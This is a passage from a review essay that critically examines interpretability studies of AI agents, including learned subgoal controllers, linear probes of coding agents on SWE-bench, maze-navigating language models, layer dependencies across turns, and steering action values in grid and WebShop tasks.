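The forced-switching result shows that keeping a code active matters. The forced-switching version could also set subgoals in the residual stream, and it sometimes succeeded early in training, but it couldn't learn from those successes.

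### What the controller may have supplied

When Kobayashi and colleagues let the base model's weights change along with the metacontroller, the metacontroller mostly switched once, at the very start, and never again (last row of the table). This result is the best reply to the objection that the metacontroller built the subgoal level itself and attached it to the base model. The metacontroller and the recordings were the same as before, so they can't by themselves account for the subgoals found in the frozen model. The ant comparison is cleaner because its base model started from pretrained weights, while the grid-world model started from random ones and so also lacked pretraining.

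Kobayashi and colleagues explain the difference by plotting the prediction error against the amount of information in the codes. The error drops sharply at the point where switches line up with subgoals, but only when the base model is frozen. They conclude that pretraining organises the base model's activity by subgoal, which makes a code that identifies the subgoal especially useful. If the base model can still change, training presumably lowers the error in other ways.

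The same kind of linear controller also generalised better when the base model had trained for longer. If the controllers had supplied all the structure, the base model's training should have mattered much less.

However, this is better evidence that the base model has skills that can be switched on than that it has a part that switches them. The base model can evidently go to red, and a change in the middle of the network can activate that skill. But in the successful runs, the metacontroller stored the current subgoal in $z_t$ and used $\beta_t$ to determine when to move on. Without the metacontroller, the base model repeated sequences from its training and didn't combine subgoals in new ways. The hybrid models of Venhoff and colleagues also don't show that a network can switch its own skills, because one network determined when to use another's reasoning skills.

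Of the five tests, the base model passes the one for encoding, and its later actions change when the controllers set activity in the middle of the network. It is less clear whether the base model can keep a subgoal stable by itself, since the metacontroller holds the subgoal steady from outside. The ant still walks competently when a controller changes its destination, which is half of a double dissociation. The other half would require a disturbance that made the ant stumble while it kept heading for the right colour.

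Activation patching could test the base model without a trained controller, by copying mid-depth activity from a run heading for red into a run heading for blue. If the network then went to red, it would be using a subgoal that it had represented itself.

The tasks also make subgoals unusually easy to find. The experts pursued one colour at a time, so dividing a recording by colour is close to the shortest way to describe it. Subgoals are less clear on a shopping site, where filling in an address form could count as one or six. The metacontroller also worked better with cleaner demonstrations, so Kobayashi and colleagues removed the random actions from its training recordings, although the base model tolerated them. Recordings of people using computers contain many detours and misplaced clicks. Kobayashi and colleagues urge caution because the setup was controlled, and suggest trying reasoning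 in language models next.

### Replications and language-model versions

Independent support is limited so far. The PyPI page for *metacontroller-pytorch*, an open-source version of the method, credits a contributor with replicating the division into interpretable segments on BabyAI, another grid world. The page lists no success rates and no replication of the reinforcement learning, the part that most needs replicating.

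*Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) describes the closest method for a language model, which divides text into chunks of four tokens and picks one of 32 codes for each. Each code has its own steering vector, which the method adds to the residual stream at every token in the chunk. During training, it samples eight sequences of codes for a text, keeps the one that makes the text most probable, and updates the codes, the component that chooses them, and the language model together. Across 24 combinations of models and question sets, the method scored 6.6 percentage points higher on average than ordinary fine-tuning. In six-digit addition and similar arithmetic, removing a particular code affected a particular part of the calculation, though nobody had labelled the parts.

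So codes with distinct effects can form even when the language model isn't frozen. This doesn't contradict Kobayashi and colleagues, because the chunks have a fixed length and the method can't collapse into a single switch at the start. The method also never has to learn when a subgoal ends, and its four-token chunks are about as long as one click command. *OLLM* (2026) adds a choice of latent options to a language model and improves its mathematical reasoning, but the options come from supervised training, and reinforcement learning over them is planned for future work.

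Another approach keeps the subgoal in text. In *HiPER* (2026), one language model writes three things at each step: whether to keep or switch the subgoal, the subgoal itself, and the action. People can read the subgoal directly, but as with other written plans, the action may not depend on it. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026) builds on HiPER and aims for subgoals that last through several actions and change only when they are complete or no longer appropriate. The metacontroller lost this kind of timing when its base model was not frozen, and it almost never switched. A learned switch seems to need something that keeps it at the right timescale, and freezing the base model did that in the experiments of Kobayashi and colleagues.

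## What coding and navigation agents encode about their coming steps

Kobayashi and colleagues found subgoals in small networks trained on two simple tasks. Subgoals are harder to look for in full-size language models that work as agents, because the runs are long and nobody has labelled where one subgoal ends and the next begins. Researchers have therefore mostly started with facts that a program can check, such as whether the agent's code passes its tests or which way the agent moves next.

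### Reading the state of a program

Silva and colleagues had two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, repair software from two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. An agent could take up to 100 steps per task to read files, edit code and run tests. The researchers collected 22,714 runs and saved the residual stream at every fifth token the model generated. After each edit, they checked four properties of the program:

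- Well-formedness: the program parses or compiles.
- Full correctness: it passes the benchmark's tests.
- Partial correctness: fewer tests fail than at the start of the task.
- Regression: a test that passed at the start now fails.

They fitted linear probes to each property and scored them by AUC, short for "area under the curve" and the same measure as AUROC. Take one moment when the program passes its tests and one when it fails. The AUC is the probability that the probe gives the passing moment the higher score $s$, with ties counting half:

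$$\text{AUC} = P(s_{\text{pass}} > s_{\text{fail}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, P(s_{\text{pass}} = s_{\text{fail}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5. An AUC of 0.83 means that the probe orders about 83 of 100 such pairs correctly, which is not the same as judging 83% of single moments correctly. These are the best scores across the five network layers that Silva and colleagues probed:

| Property | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
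|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Full correctness | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Except for well-formedness, the scores usually peaked in the middle of the network. For Qwen on Verified, the full-correctness probe scored 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40, the last layer. For Laguna on Pro, the well-formedness probe already scored 0.76 at layer 1, almost as much as at its best layer. Little computation has happened by then, so the probe probably detects something simple. Pro mixes several programming languages, and if programs in some of them fail to compile more often, the probe could score well just by recognising the language. The well-formedness probes also did little better than chance when Silva and colleagues moved them from one benchmark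 to the other, while the two kinds of correctness probe still scored 0.63 to 0.78.

A shortcut could also explain some of the correctness and regression scores. Before an agent's first edit, the program is still the one the benchmark supplied, which fails some of its tests by design, so full correctness is always false. Partial correctness and regression are false as well, because both compare the program with its starting state. A probe could therefore beat chance on these three of the four properties by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Refitting the probes only on moments after the first edit would show how much of the scores this explains.

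### What the 25-step horizon measures

The more surprising claim concerns the future. Silva and colleagues fitted further probes to predict the program's properties $k$ steps later, for values of $k$ up to 50, and call the reach of these predictions the agent's "latent programming horizon". These are the approximate scores for full correctness in Laguna, at the best layer:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
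|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The scores fall steeply for about 25 steps and then level off. Qwen's curves have the same shape. Silva and colleagues left out the last 50 steps of each run so that they could use the same moments for every value of $k$. This excluded the runs shorter than 50 steps, nearly half of the total. They repeated the analysis up to 15 steps ahead with almost all the runs and got similar curves.

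The paper puts the horizon at roughly 25 steps, which is where the curve flattens. But its criterion for the horizon is prediction above chance, and the scores are still above chance at 50 steps. By that criterion, the horizon on Pro would be at least 50 steps, longer than many whole runs.

Some of the apparent foresight comes from labels that stay the same. In a hypothetical run of 52 steps with edits at steps 20 and 40, a probe that looks ten steps ahead can start from steps 1 to 42. For 22 of those steps, no edit occurs within the next ten, so the program ten steps later is the same as the current one. At 25 steps ahead, the program in this run will always have changed, but the label will stay the same if both edits fail the tests.

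Persistent labels would make the score decline with distance, because an edit becomes more likely as the distance grows. A score that reflected task difficulty wouldn't decline, since a hard task is as hard at step 50 as at step 1. Together, the two effects could produce the published curve, which falls steeply and then levels off, even in an agent that anticipates nothing. The shuffled-label check doesn't rule out either explanation.

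Counting ahead in edits instead of steps would be a better test. Researchers could take the model's activity just before each edit to a failing program and see whether a probe can distinguish the edits that repair it from those that don't. The current label would be "failing" in every case, so it couldn't help the probe. Researchers would also have to match the cases by the number of edits so far, since later edits may succeed more often.

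Even a probe that passed this test would predict only whether the agent will succeed, which is closer to a value estimate than to a plan. A teacher can often tell that a student will fail an exam without knowing what the student will write. To find a plan, researchers would need labels for specific actions, such as which file the agent will edit next or which of two repairs it will choose.

Labels like these would also help with interventions, which Silva and colleagues leave to future work. They acknowledge that their probes don't show whether the agent uses the information. If someone steered the agent towards "fails its tests" and the code got worse, that would be weak evidence that it does, because almost any damage to the model makes its code worse. Steering it from one correct repair to another would be stronger evidence, because that is much less likely to happen by accident.

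The labels are also partly wrong. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on SWE-bench Verified describes an audit that OpenAI released that February. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or a sixth of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. A correct repair to one of these problems is therefore labelled a failure in every run. Random label errors would lower a probe's score, but these errors occur on particular tasks, so a probe could also raise its score by recognising the kind of task where correct repairs are marked as failures. Recomputing the scores without the flawed problems would show how much these errors affect them.

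### Hard tasks and failing runs

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested the difficulty objection in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* by comparing failed and successful attempts at the same task by the same model. They used several collections of agent runs, including the SWE-bench Verified runs that Silva and colleagues had published.

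Their opening example uses two repair tasks from Django, a web framework. An agent solved one of them in nine of ten attempts and the other in only one of ten. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9. There are 10 failed and 10 successful runs, and so 100 pairs. The predictor orders 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets 1 wrong:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{81 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 18}{100} = 0.90$$

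Every attempt at the same task gets the same score, so the AUC within either task is exactly 0.5. This weakness is hard to see in large benchmarks because almost all pairs come from different tasks. In the Laguna runs, only about 0.07% of pairs compare two attempts at the same task.

A predictor using only the failure rates scored up to 0.945 across all tasks in these collections. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared attempts at the same task, predictors limited to the early part of a run did poorly, scoring about 0.50 to 0.55, whether they used probes on the model's internal activity or the transcript. Scores improved later in the run and were higher for weaker agents. The researchers also cite a model by Ge and colleagues that predicts success on unseen SWE-bench Verified tasks from the problem statement alone, with an AUC of 0.786.

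That is close to the 0.83 that Silva and colleagues report for full correctness, but Ge and colleagues predict whether an agent will solve the task, while Silva and colleagues probe whether the program passes its tests at a given moment. The within-task results therefore don't refute the probes of the current program. They do make difficulty the more likely explanation for the plateau at long distances, where a probe has to predict something close to the final result.

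High early scores in other studies deserve similar caution. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), a study of when to abort failing agents, reports an AUC of 0.86 for one model after a single round of TextCraft, a game about crafting items. The agent has barely acted, so the score may mostly reflect how hard the item is to make. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, another model's score rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3. This rise seems more likely to reflect information about the run itself, though each round's score covers only the runs still in progress.

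*Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) tests whether a probe of an agent's internal state just before an action can predict that the agent will soon need something from memory. It usefully compares the probe with baseline predictors that see only the visible text or simple facts about the run. The paper claims only a predictive relationship, not a causal one.

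### A language model looking for a key

A grid world avoids some of these problems, because the labels are single moves that change often. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. At each step, the model receives a text map of a small maze, with one token for each square. It reasons in writing, chooses one move and then gets an updated map.

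In mazes with a locked door, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every run. Fetching the key is a subgoal that takes several moves, so the agent's behaviour counts as competent planning. But the map stays in view and the prompt explains what keys and doors do, so the agent could work out again on each turn that it needs the key.

The agent was also drawn to keys that had no use. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards the key. In open space, about half of all moves bring the agent closer to any given square, so the 75% is weaker evidence than it looks. In mazes with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, it collected the key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect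 that the model has learned from text about games that keys bring progress. If so, some of its subgoals come from its training and could not be inferred from its instructions alone.

The researchers then tried to reconstruct the map from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. Their probe took this activity and the coordinates of one square as input, and classified the square as a wall, open space, the agent or the goal. A probe with a hidden layer was right about 70% of the time. The map it recovered was blurred, often with several neighbouring squares labelled as the goal. Its best predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average.

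A linear probe scored only 39.1% on 11-by-11 mazes, where the other probe scored 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues infer that the model stores the map non-linearly, but the probe's design may be a better explanation. A linear probe adds separate contributions from the model's activity and the coordinates, so it can't capture how the two interact, which is necessary for finding the goal. The probes for the Sokoban network avoided this problem because they read each square from its own place in memory.

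On average, 57.9% of the agent's moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the blurred, decoded one. This suggests that some of its mistakes come from planning sensibly with a poor picture of the maze. But two of the four moves are often equally good in open space, so many moves would be right by luck even in an unrelated map. Testing the same moves against a map decoded from a different maze would show how many.

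### Sequences of moves before and after reasoning

Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the next ten moves. They took the activity at three formatting tokens, either just before the model begins its written reasoning or just after it finishes. A small transformer then predicted all ten moves at once. This keeps it from using its guess for one move to make the next look consistent. They scored it by how often the first $N$ moves were all correct, and these are the results for the best decoder:

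| Moves that must all be correct | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 7.3% | Lower | 0.1% |
| 6 | 5.0% | Lower | 0.02% |
| 7 | 3.8% | Lower | 0.006% |

After reasoning, the next move is much easier to read, and the advantage lasts up to four moves. From five moves on, the activity from before reasoning gives better results. Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. If the first move is correct, the average chance of getting each of the next four right is

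$$\left(\frac{0.073}{0.415}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.65$$

before reasoning, and below $(0.073/0.665)^{1/4} \approx 0.58$ after it. Reasoning makes the first move more readable and the continuation less so.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the whole maze to the next move. This fits the drop in the decoded map's accuracy, from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The shift also makes sense for this agent because it needs to output only one move before it sees a new map. Keeping moves two to ten in mind when it acts would be of little use if it can work them out again on the next turn.

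However, the model can use much more than the activity at a few tokens. The longer plan may still exist at earlier positions, where later tokens can read it, much as most of the open models in the rhyme experiments went back to the rhyme word. Even the next move is only partly present at these tokens. The paper notes that after reasoning, the model gives its chosen action a probability of nearly 1, yet the decoder recovers that action only two times in three. The model may well pick up the move from its written reasoning when it writes the answer a few tokens later.

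The evidence for long plans is also weaker than a comparison of 7.3% with 0.1% implies, because paths through a maze tend to go straight. If 70% of moves repeat the previous one (an invented figure), a predictor can get five in a row right $0.25 \times 0.7^4 \approx 6\%$ of the time by guessing the first move and repeating it. A fair baseline would use such a rule with the maze's real statistics. With 300 test runs, 7.3% is about 22 runs, so the crossing at five moves could also shift if the experiment were repeated.

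A decoder with a few layers might also solve part of the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues argue against this, noting that a four-layer decoder did no better overall than a two-layer one. That is reasonable evidence, but the four-layer decoder may have had too little data to do better, since all the decoders learned from 3,000 runs.

Finally, the researchers tried activation patching. They moved the agent or the goal in a copy of the maze so that a different move became correct, then copied the model's activity on one version into its run on the other. Patching one layer at a time, at three depths and four kinds of position, never changed the move in 456 attempts. Patching all layers at once changed it, but only at the map tokens or at the token right before the answer. These successes reveal little about planning, because replacing all the activity at the map tokens amounts to showing the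 model a different maze, and doing so right before the answer comes close to replacing the answer.

The 456 failures are more informative because they include the formatting tokens where the decoder had found the upcoming moves. Over short distances, this agent passes the encoding test for a planning level, but nobody has shown that it uses the information the decoder reads.

### Network layers across an agent's turns

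Cui and Luo (2026), in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, ask whether a model uses more of its network layers as an agent's task goes on. Their method doesn't require anyone to label a plan. They skip one layer $s$ from some position $p$ onwards, so that the vectors pass it unchanged, and measure how much this alters what a later layer $l$ adds:

$$E^{(r)}(s, l) = \max_p \frac{\big\| C_l^{(r)} - \tilde{C}_l^{(r)} \big\|}{\big\| C_l^{(r)} \big\|}$$

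Here $r$ is the turn, $C_l^{(r)}$ is what layer $l$ normally adds to the residual stream, and $\tilde{C}_l^{(r)}$ is what it adds after the skip. If skipping layer 10 changes layer 30's contribution by half its usual size, the "future effect" is 0.5. The formula takes the maximum over positions because Cui and Luo expect the important reasoning steps to be rare.

In a coding task with Qwen3-30B-Thinking, few layers depended strongly on one another in the first turn, and those that did were mostly close together. By the fourth turn, strong dependencies ran through nearly the whole network. Skipping middle and late layers had little effect on the model's later predictions at first, but much more by the fourth turn. Cui and Luo conclude that agents use more of their depth as the reasoning gets harder.

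Growing context length is a simpler possible explanation. Each turn adds text to the input, so the maximum covers more positions. If each position had an independent 1% chance of showing a strong effect, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ with 100 positions, and it would be almost certain with 1,000. The map of dependencies would fill up even if the model processed every position exactly as before. The true numbers will differ, and positions in a text aren't independent, but longer inputs will almost certainly still bias the maximum upward.

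Cui and Luo found that the pattern recurs in two separate sets of tasks, and when Qwen3 reads runs that another model, Minimax, generated. The pattern is therefore unlikely to come from one odd task or from Qwen3's familiarity with its own writing. But length and complexity both increase with every turn in all of these runs, so these checks can't separate their effects. Researchers could pad the first turn with irrelevant log files until it is as long as the fourth, replace the maximum with an average, and compare turns of equal length that differ in difficulty. If the dependencies still spread, the case for deeper processing would be much stronger.

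The paper also uses two measures to estimate how deep in the network the work is done. A layer can add a vector that points with the existing one and amplifies it, or against it and corrects it. The first measure is the depth of the last lasting change from correcting to amplifying. The second passes each layer's activity straight to the model's output stage and finds the depth at which the next-token prediction becomes fairly similar to the final one. The table gives both as fractions of the network's depth, for research, coding and table-processing tasks in that order.

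| Model | Direction settles | Output approaches its final form |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.40, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.92, 0.92, 0.94 |
| Minimax-M2 | 0.26, 0.47, 0.32 | 0.89, 0.90, 0.94 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.28, 0.74, 0.74 | 0.67, 0.70, 0.78 |

In Qwen, the direction settles before the middle of the network and the output only near its end. The measures describe the geometry of the vectors, and the same sequence occurs for each token, whether it belongs to a subgoal or a file name, so it doesn't establish that the first part plans and the second executes. Cui and Luo took the measures from a study of ordinary language models, which had also found that the later half of the network mostly refines the output. GLM doesn't show the sequence consistently, since in coding its output approaches the final form slightly before the direction settles. The results therefore describe how models use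 depth, and leave open whether any layers hold a subgoal.

### Models that operate screens

No published study seems to have tested whether a screen-operating model has separate planning and execution levels inside. Existing studies of these models' internals are about single clicks or the decision to stop.

Lin, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Before Decoding?*, studied how models find a target on a screenshot. They tracked the attention that the latest token pays to each part of the image, first when the model has read the whole input and then as it writes the coordinates. To measure how spread out the attention is, they used

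$$\sigma^2 = \sum_i a_i \, \| p_i - \mu \|^2$$

where $a_i$ is the attention to image patch $i$, $p_i$ is the patch's position and $\mu$ is the average position weighted by attention. If half the attention is on "Edit" and half on "Delete", 200 pixels away, each is 100 pixels from the average and $\sigma^2$ is 10,000. If all of it moves to "Edit", $\sigma^2$ drops to about zero.

After Qwen3-VL-8B had read the input, its attention was spread over several candidates, and it narrowed sharply once the model began to write. When the final click was wrong, attention usually stayed away from the target the whole time the model was writing the coordinates. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model picks its target while reading and only refines the position afterwards. Reading does seem to produce a shortlist, but attention settles on one region only when writing starts, so the model may make its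 final choice then.

Their remedy has the model read the screen a second time, with its own shortlist added to the input. This raised accuracy on a difficult set of screenshots by 2.1 to 4.3 percentage points in four models, including two built to operate interfaces. The gain is consistent with their account, although a second reading might help for other reasons.

Choosing "Edit" before finding its exact pixels separates what to click from where to click, but both steps belong to execution because the instruction has already named the element. The method could still be useful for studying planning, since it shows which button the model has selected before it clicks. Researchers could disturb that selection and check whether the agent's subgoal stays intact. This would test the half of the double dissociation that is missing for most of the networks studied so far.

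*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (2026) comes closest to intervening on something broader than a single click. Its method detects when a request can't be carried out, then steers the model's activity towards ending the task. An agent asked to edit an address that doesn't exist would stop instead of clicking around. This changes whether the agent continues but not which subgoal it pursues, and an agent could have a general tendency to stop without representing any subgoals.

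*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) instead adds look-ahead from outside the agent. It leaves an existing agent frozen and trains another model on the actions the agent proposes, so that the added model's internal activity carries information about what each action would lead to. It uses internal activity partly because models trained to draw the next screen sometimes just copy the current one. A probe takes a similar shortcut when it predicts the future by decoding the present. Any look-ahead in this design happens in the added model, so it isn't evidence about whether the agent looks ahead on its own.

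### Models that control robots

Vision-language-action models, the robotic counterpart of screen-operating agents, take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. More researchers have studied the internals of these models than those of screen-operating agents. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) cites half a dozen studies that find or steer internal features, including *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026).

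Many of these studies use sparse autoencoders, which produce the same kind of features as the transcoders in the rhyme experiments but learn to reconstruct their own input. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) uses such features to detect and explain failures, and tests whether the model uses a feature by fixing it at a high value while the robot acts. A feature for closing the gripper would belong to execution, while one for "fetch the cup first" could represent a subgoal, but only if it stayed active through many different movements.

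*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* comes a little closer to the level of the task. It reports directions for steering seven quantities in the robot model OpenVLA-OFT, four of which are task-relevant distances. The method chooses each direction by calculating how a small change in the model's activity would pass through the part that produces movements. But a distance to an object changes with every movement, unlike a subgoal, which should stay fixed until the robot achieves it.

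Some robot models are designed with planning and execution levels. The model in *Actions as Language* (2025) writes the next subtask, then a plan for moving the arm, and then the movement, all as text. Because one network produces all three, researchers could run the same test as for other written plans, changing the subtask but not the instruction.

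## When what an agent represents and what it does come apart

An agent sometimes picks a poor action even though a probe can read the better one from its internal activity. For example, the shopping-site agent might click "Offers" while the probe ranks "Account" higher. If the model itself computes that ranking, then evaluating actions and selecting one are at least partly separate functions. Leela, the chess network, similarly looked ahead correctly and then played a quieter, weaker move.

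A planner–executor split predicts a slightly different mismatch, in which the agent aims for "Account" but a faulty executor misses it. An agent that rates "Account" higher but chooses "Offers" has failed earlier, in turning its evaluation into a decision. This is also only half of a double dissociation. The other half would be an agent that evaluates the options wrongly but reliably chooses the one it rates highest.

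### Action values in a grid and a shop

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the mismatch occurs in three open models: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B. It starts from a common failure, in which an agent alternates between the same two actions without making progress. In one task, 81.2% of the smaller Qwen model's runs contained such a loop.

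That task is a five-by-five grid with obstacles. The agent sees only the four neighbouring squares, but the prompt lists every square it has seen so far, and it has 24 steps to reach the goal. Luo and colleagues define the value of a move $a$ in situation $s$ as

$$V(s,a) = -d(s_a, g)$$

where $s_a$ is the square the move leads to, $g$ is the goal, and $d$ is the length of the shortest path on the map so far, counting unseen squares as free. If going up leaves five steps and going right leaves three, the values are −5 and −3, so right is better. A linear probe predicts the values of all four moves from the activity at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

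WebShop, the simulated shopping site, has no map from which to calculate values. Luo and colleagues therefore let the model finish the shopping trip 40 times after each candidate click and averaged the rewards:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \frac{1}{40} \sum_{c=1}^{40} R^{(c)}(s,a)$$

The reward $R$ runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the purchased product fits the request. Here the probe compares the activity at two products in the list of allowed clicks and predicts which has the higher average reward. The list shows each product only as a code such as B09LSKQF8C, so any information in that activity about how well the product fits must come from earlier in the prompt.

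The table shows how often the probe's top choice (the readout) and the model's own choice were right at the same decision.

| Task and model | Both right | Readout right, action wrong | Readout wrong, action right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen 7B | 39.6% | 58.3% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS | 62.2% | 37.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen 32B | 64.0% | 34.2% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen 7B | 40.4% | 43.9% | 8.3% | 7.4% |
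| WebShop, GPT-OSS | 42.5% | 39.8% | 12.7% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen 32B | 40.4% | 39.8% | 9.5% | 10.3% |

Luo and colleagues call this gap "value-policy dissociation" and stress that cases where the readout is right and the action wrong far outnumber the reverse. But most of this imbalance follows from the readout being more accurate than the model's actions. For Qwen 7B in the grid, the readout was right 97.9% of the time and the action 41.4%. If the two were independent, the readout would be right and the action wrong in $0.979 \times 0.586 \approx 57\%$ of cases, close to the 58.3% in the table.

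Checking whether the errors coincide is more informative. If a model chose using the value the probe reads, it should choose worse when that value is wrong. In WebShop, Qwen 7B chose correctly in 48% of cases when the probed value was right and in 53% when it was wrong. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 52% and 72%. The probed value therefore had no visible influence on these choices. This is consistent with Luo and colleagues' conclusion that the models represent the value but fail to use it, and equally consistent with the value being computed by the probe and never by the models.

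The WebShop percentages also cover only some of an agent's clicks. Luo and colleagues kept only pages where the model picked at least two different products when sampled repeatedly, so its choice was already inconsistent at many of these decisions.

### Whether the values are the model's own

A probe trained on correct values may compute something the model itself never computes. The grid prompt gives the agent's position, the goal and the known obstacles. Linear probes on the activity at the end of that prompt recovered all 25 squares of the map correctly in 72% to 80% of cases. A value probe could therefore add up simple clues, such as a penalty for moving up when the square above is blocked, and on such a small board this might approximate the correct values fairly well.

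Luo and colleagues used a baseline that ranks moves by Manhattan distance, the number of rows plus the number of columns between a square and the goal, ignoring obstacles. The readout also ranked moves correctly where a known obstacle forces a detour, so it must draw on more than Manhattan distance. They then fitted a probe that predicts the remaining distance from every square at once, and it became much more accurate in the middle and later layers. Because the prompt contains the whole map from the start, this improvement across layers is the best evidence that the model contributes something.

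The baseline is still weak because, unlike the probe, it has no access to the obstacles. A linear probe fitted directly to the map, the position and the goal would be a fairer baseline. If it ranked the moves about as well as the original probe, the readout wouldn't require any evaluation by the model. The higher accuracy in later layers would also be more convincing next to a curve showing how readable the plain map is at each layer.

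For WebShop, the baseline is TF-IDF, which scores a product by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight. This is a stronger baseline, since a product that matches the request's wording is often the right one. But it can't detect that "streaming box" and "media player" mean similar things. The text embeddings that Jung and colleagues used in the story experiments could, but nobody has tried them on WebShop.

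The grid results make it likely that the models represent more than a list of obstacles. They don't establish that the models rank their own moves, and testing that requires an intervention.

### Why steering along the probe does little

The obvious intervention is to push the activity in the direction that raises the probe's reading for one action. If the probe computes values as $Wh + b$, the smallest edit that changes its reading by $\delta v$ is

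$$d_{\text{probe}} = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{\dagger}\,\delta v$$

where $\dagger$ marks a generalised inverse. This edit is right for the probe, but the later network layers may read the activity differently.

Suppose an agent represents a page with two numbers, $h_1 = v + n$ and $h_2 = n$, where $v$ is the value of a click and $n$ is something unrelated, such as the length of the page. A probe recovers the value as $h_1 - h_2$. The smallest edit that raises the probe's reading by 1 adds 0.5 to $h_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from $h_2$. But when the value itself rises by 1, $h_1$ rises by 1 and $h_2$ stays the same. If the later layers select actions based on $h_1$, the edit gives them only half the natural change, and it also makes the represented page length wrong by 0.5.

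Natural Value Transport, Luo and colleagues' alternative, fits the relationship in the opposite direction, from value to activity. They collected pairs of cases $i$ with a difference in value $\Delta v_i$ and a difference in activity $\Delta h_i$, and looked for the matrix $B$ that best predicts the activity:

$$B = \arg\min_B \sum_i w_i \,\|\Delta h_i - B\,\Delta v_i\|^2 + \lambda \|B\|^2, \qquad d_{\text{NVT}} = B\,\delta v$$

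The weights $w_i$ balance the pairs and $\lambda$ keeps $B$ small. In the two-number example, this gives the natural edit, which adds 1 to $h_1$ and leaves $h_2$ unchanged. Each grid pair comes from two versions of one prompt, with the same square marked as an obstacle in one and as free in the other. Each WebShop pair is two products on the same page.

Luo and colleagues compared the methods by increasing the strength of each edit and measuring how fast the model's preference moved towards the action the readout favoured. The probe edit had little effect at its calculated size. When they enlarged it to match Natural Value Transport, it worked at some layers but in no consistent pattern. Natural Value Transport shifted preferences more consistently, mostly at later layers. Edits of the same size in random directions didn't reproduce this, nor did versions with scrambled pairings or coordinates,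 so the effect depends on the edit's direction and not just its size.

Luo and colleagues interpret the later layers as the region where value-related activity affects the choice. The grid pairs allow a simpler explanation. Marking the square above the agent as blocked changes the values of its moves and probably also the move the model prefers. Close to the output, the difference in activity within each pair will include that new preference. The edit may then carry "go right" instead of "right is better", and scrambling the pairs can't separate the two because it destroys both. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the changed prompt may alter more than value. This objection applies less to WebShop, where the models' choices hardly followed value, so a direction fitted to differences in value should contain little of the models' preference.

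The late effect differs from the result in the colour-seeking networks, where controllers worked best near the middle. The two results are compatible if a model selects a subgoal earlier than it selects a single action, but no study has compared both in one model.

### From readout to better decisions

Luo and colleagues then combined the two tools while the agents were acting, using the readout to pick the better action and Natural Value Transport to push the model towards it. In WebShop, the average reward of Qwen 32B rose from 0.358 to 0.452 over 454 episodes, and the edits changed 55.1% of the decisions they applied to. The other two models gained less, from 0.473 to 0.501 and from 0.417 to 0.458.

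In the grid, success rates rose from 14% to 30% for Qwen 7B, from 59% to 68% for Qwen 32B and from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS. Each figure comes from 100 maps, so the gain for GPT-OSS is six maps and could be chance. The program also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the best-scoring valid move. If the unsteered runs lacked this correction, the correction would explain part of the gains.

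The WebShop result shows that the edits can improve decisions, which is useful in practice, but it is weaker evidence that the model already represented which product was better. The readout was trained on labelled values and set the direction of the controller's edits, much as the metacontroller supplied subgoals to a network that couldn't switch between them by itself. An accurate predictor outside the model could have provided the same information. Running the controller with TF-IDF in place of the readout would show how much the readout adds.

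*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) gives another case in which reading a property differs from controlling it, because equally good probes led to very different control. It tested five traits in 50 scenarios. Probes explained about 79% of the variation in both the tendency to use tools and the handling of risk. Steering towards tool use made the model call tools on its own initiative moderately more often, by 0.39 standard deviations. Steering the handling of risk had no effect on this measure, and in 70% of scenarios the model called no tool.

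### Page elements that do not exist

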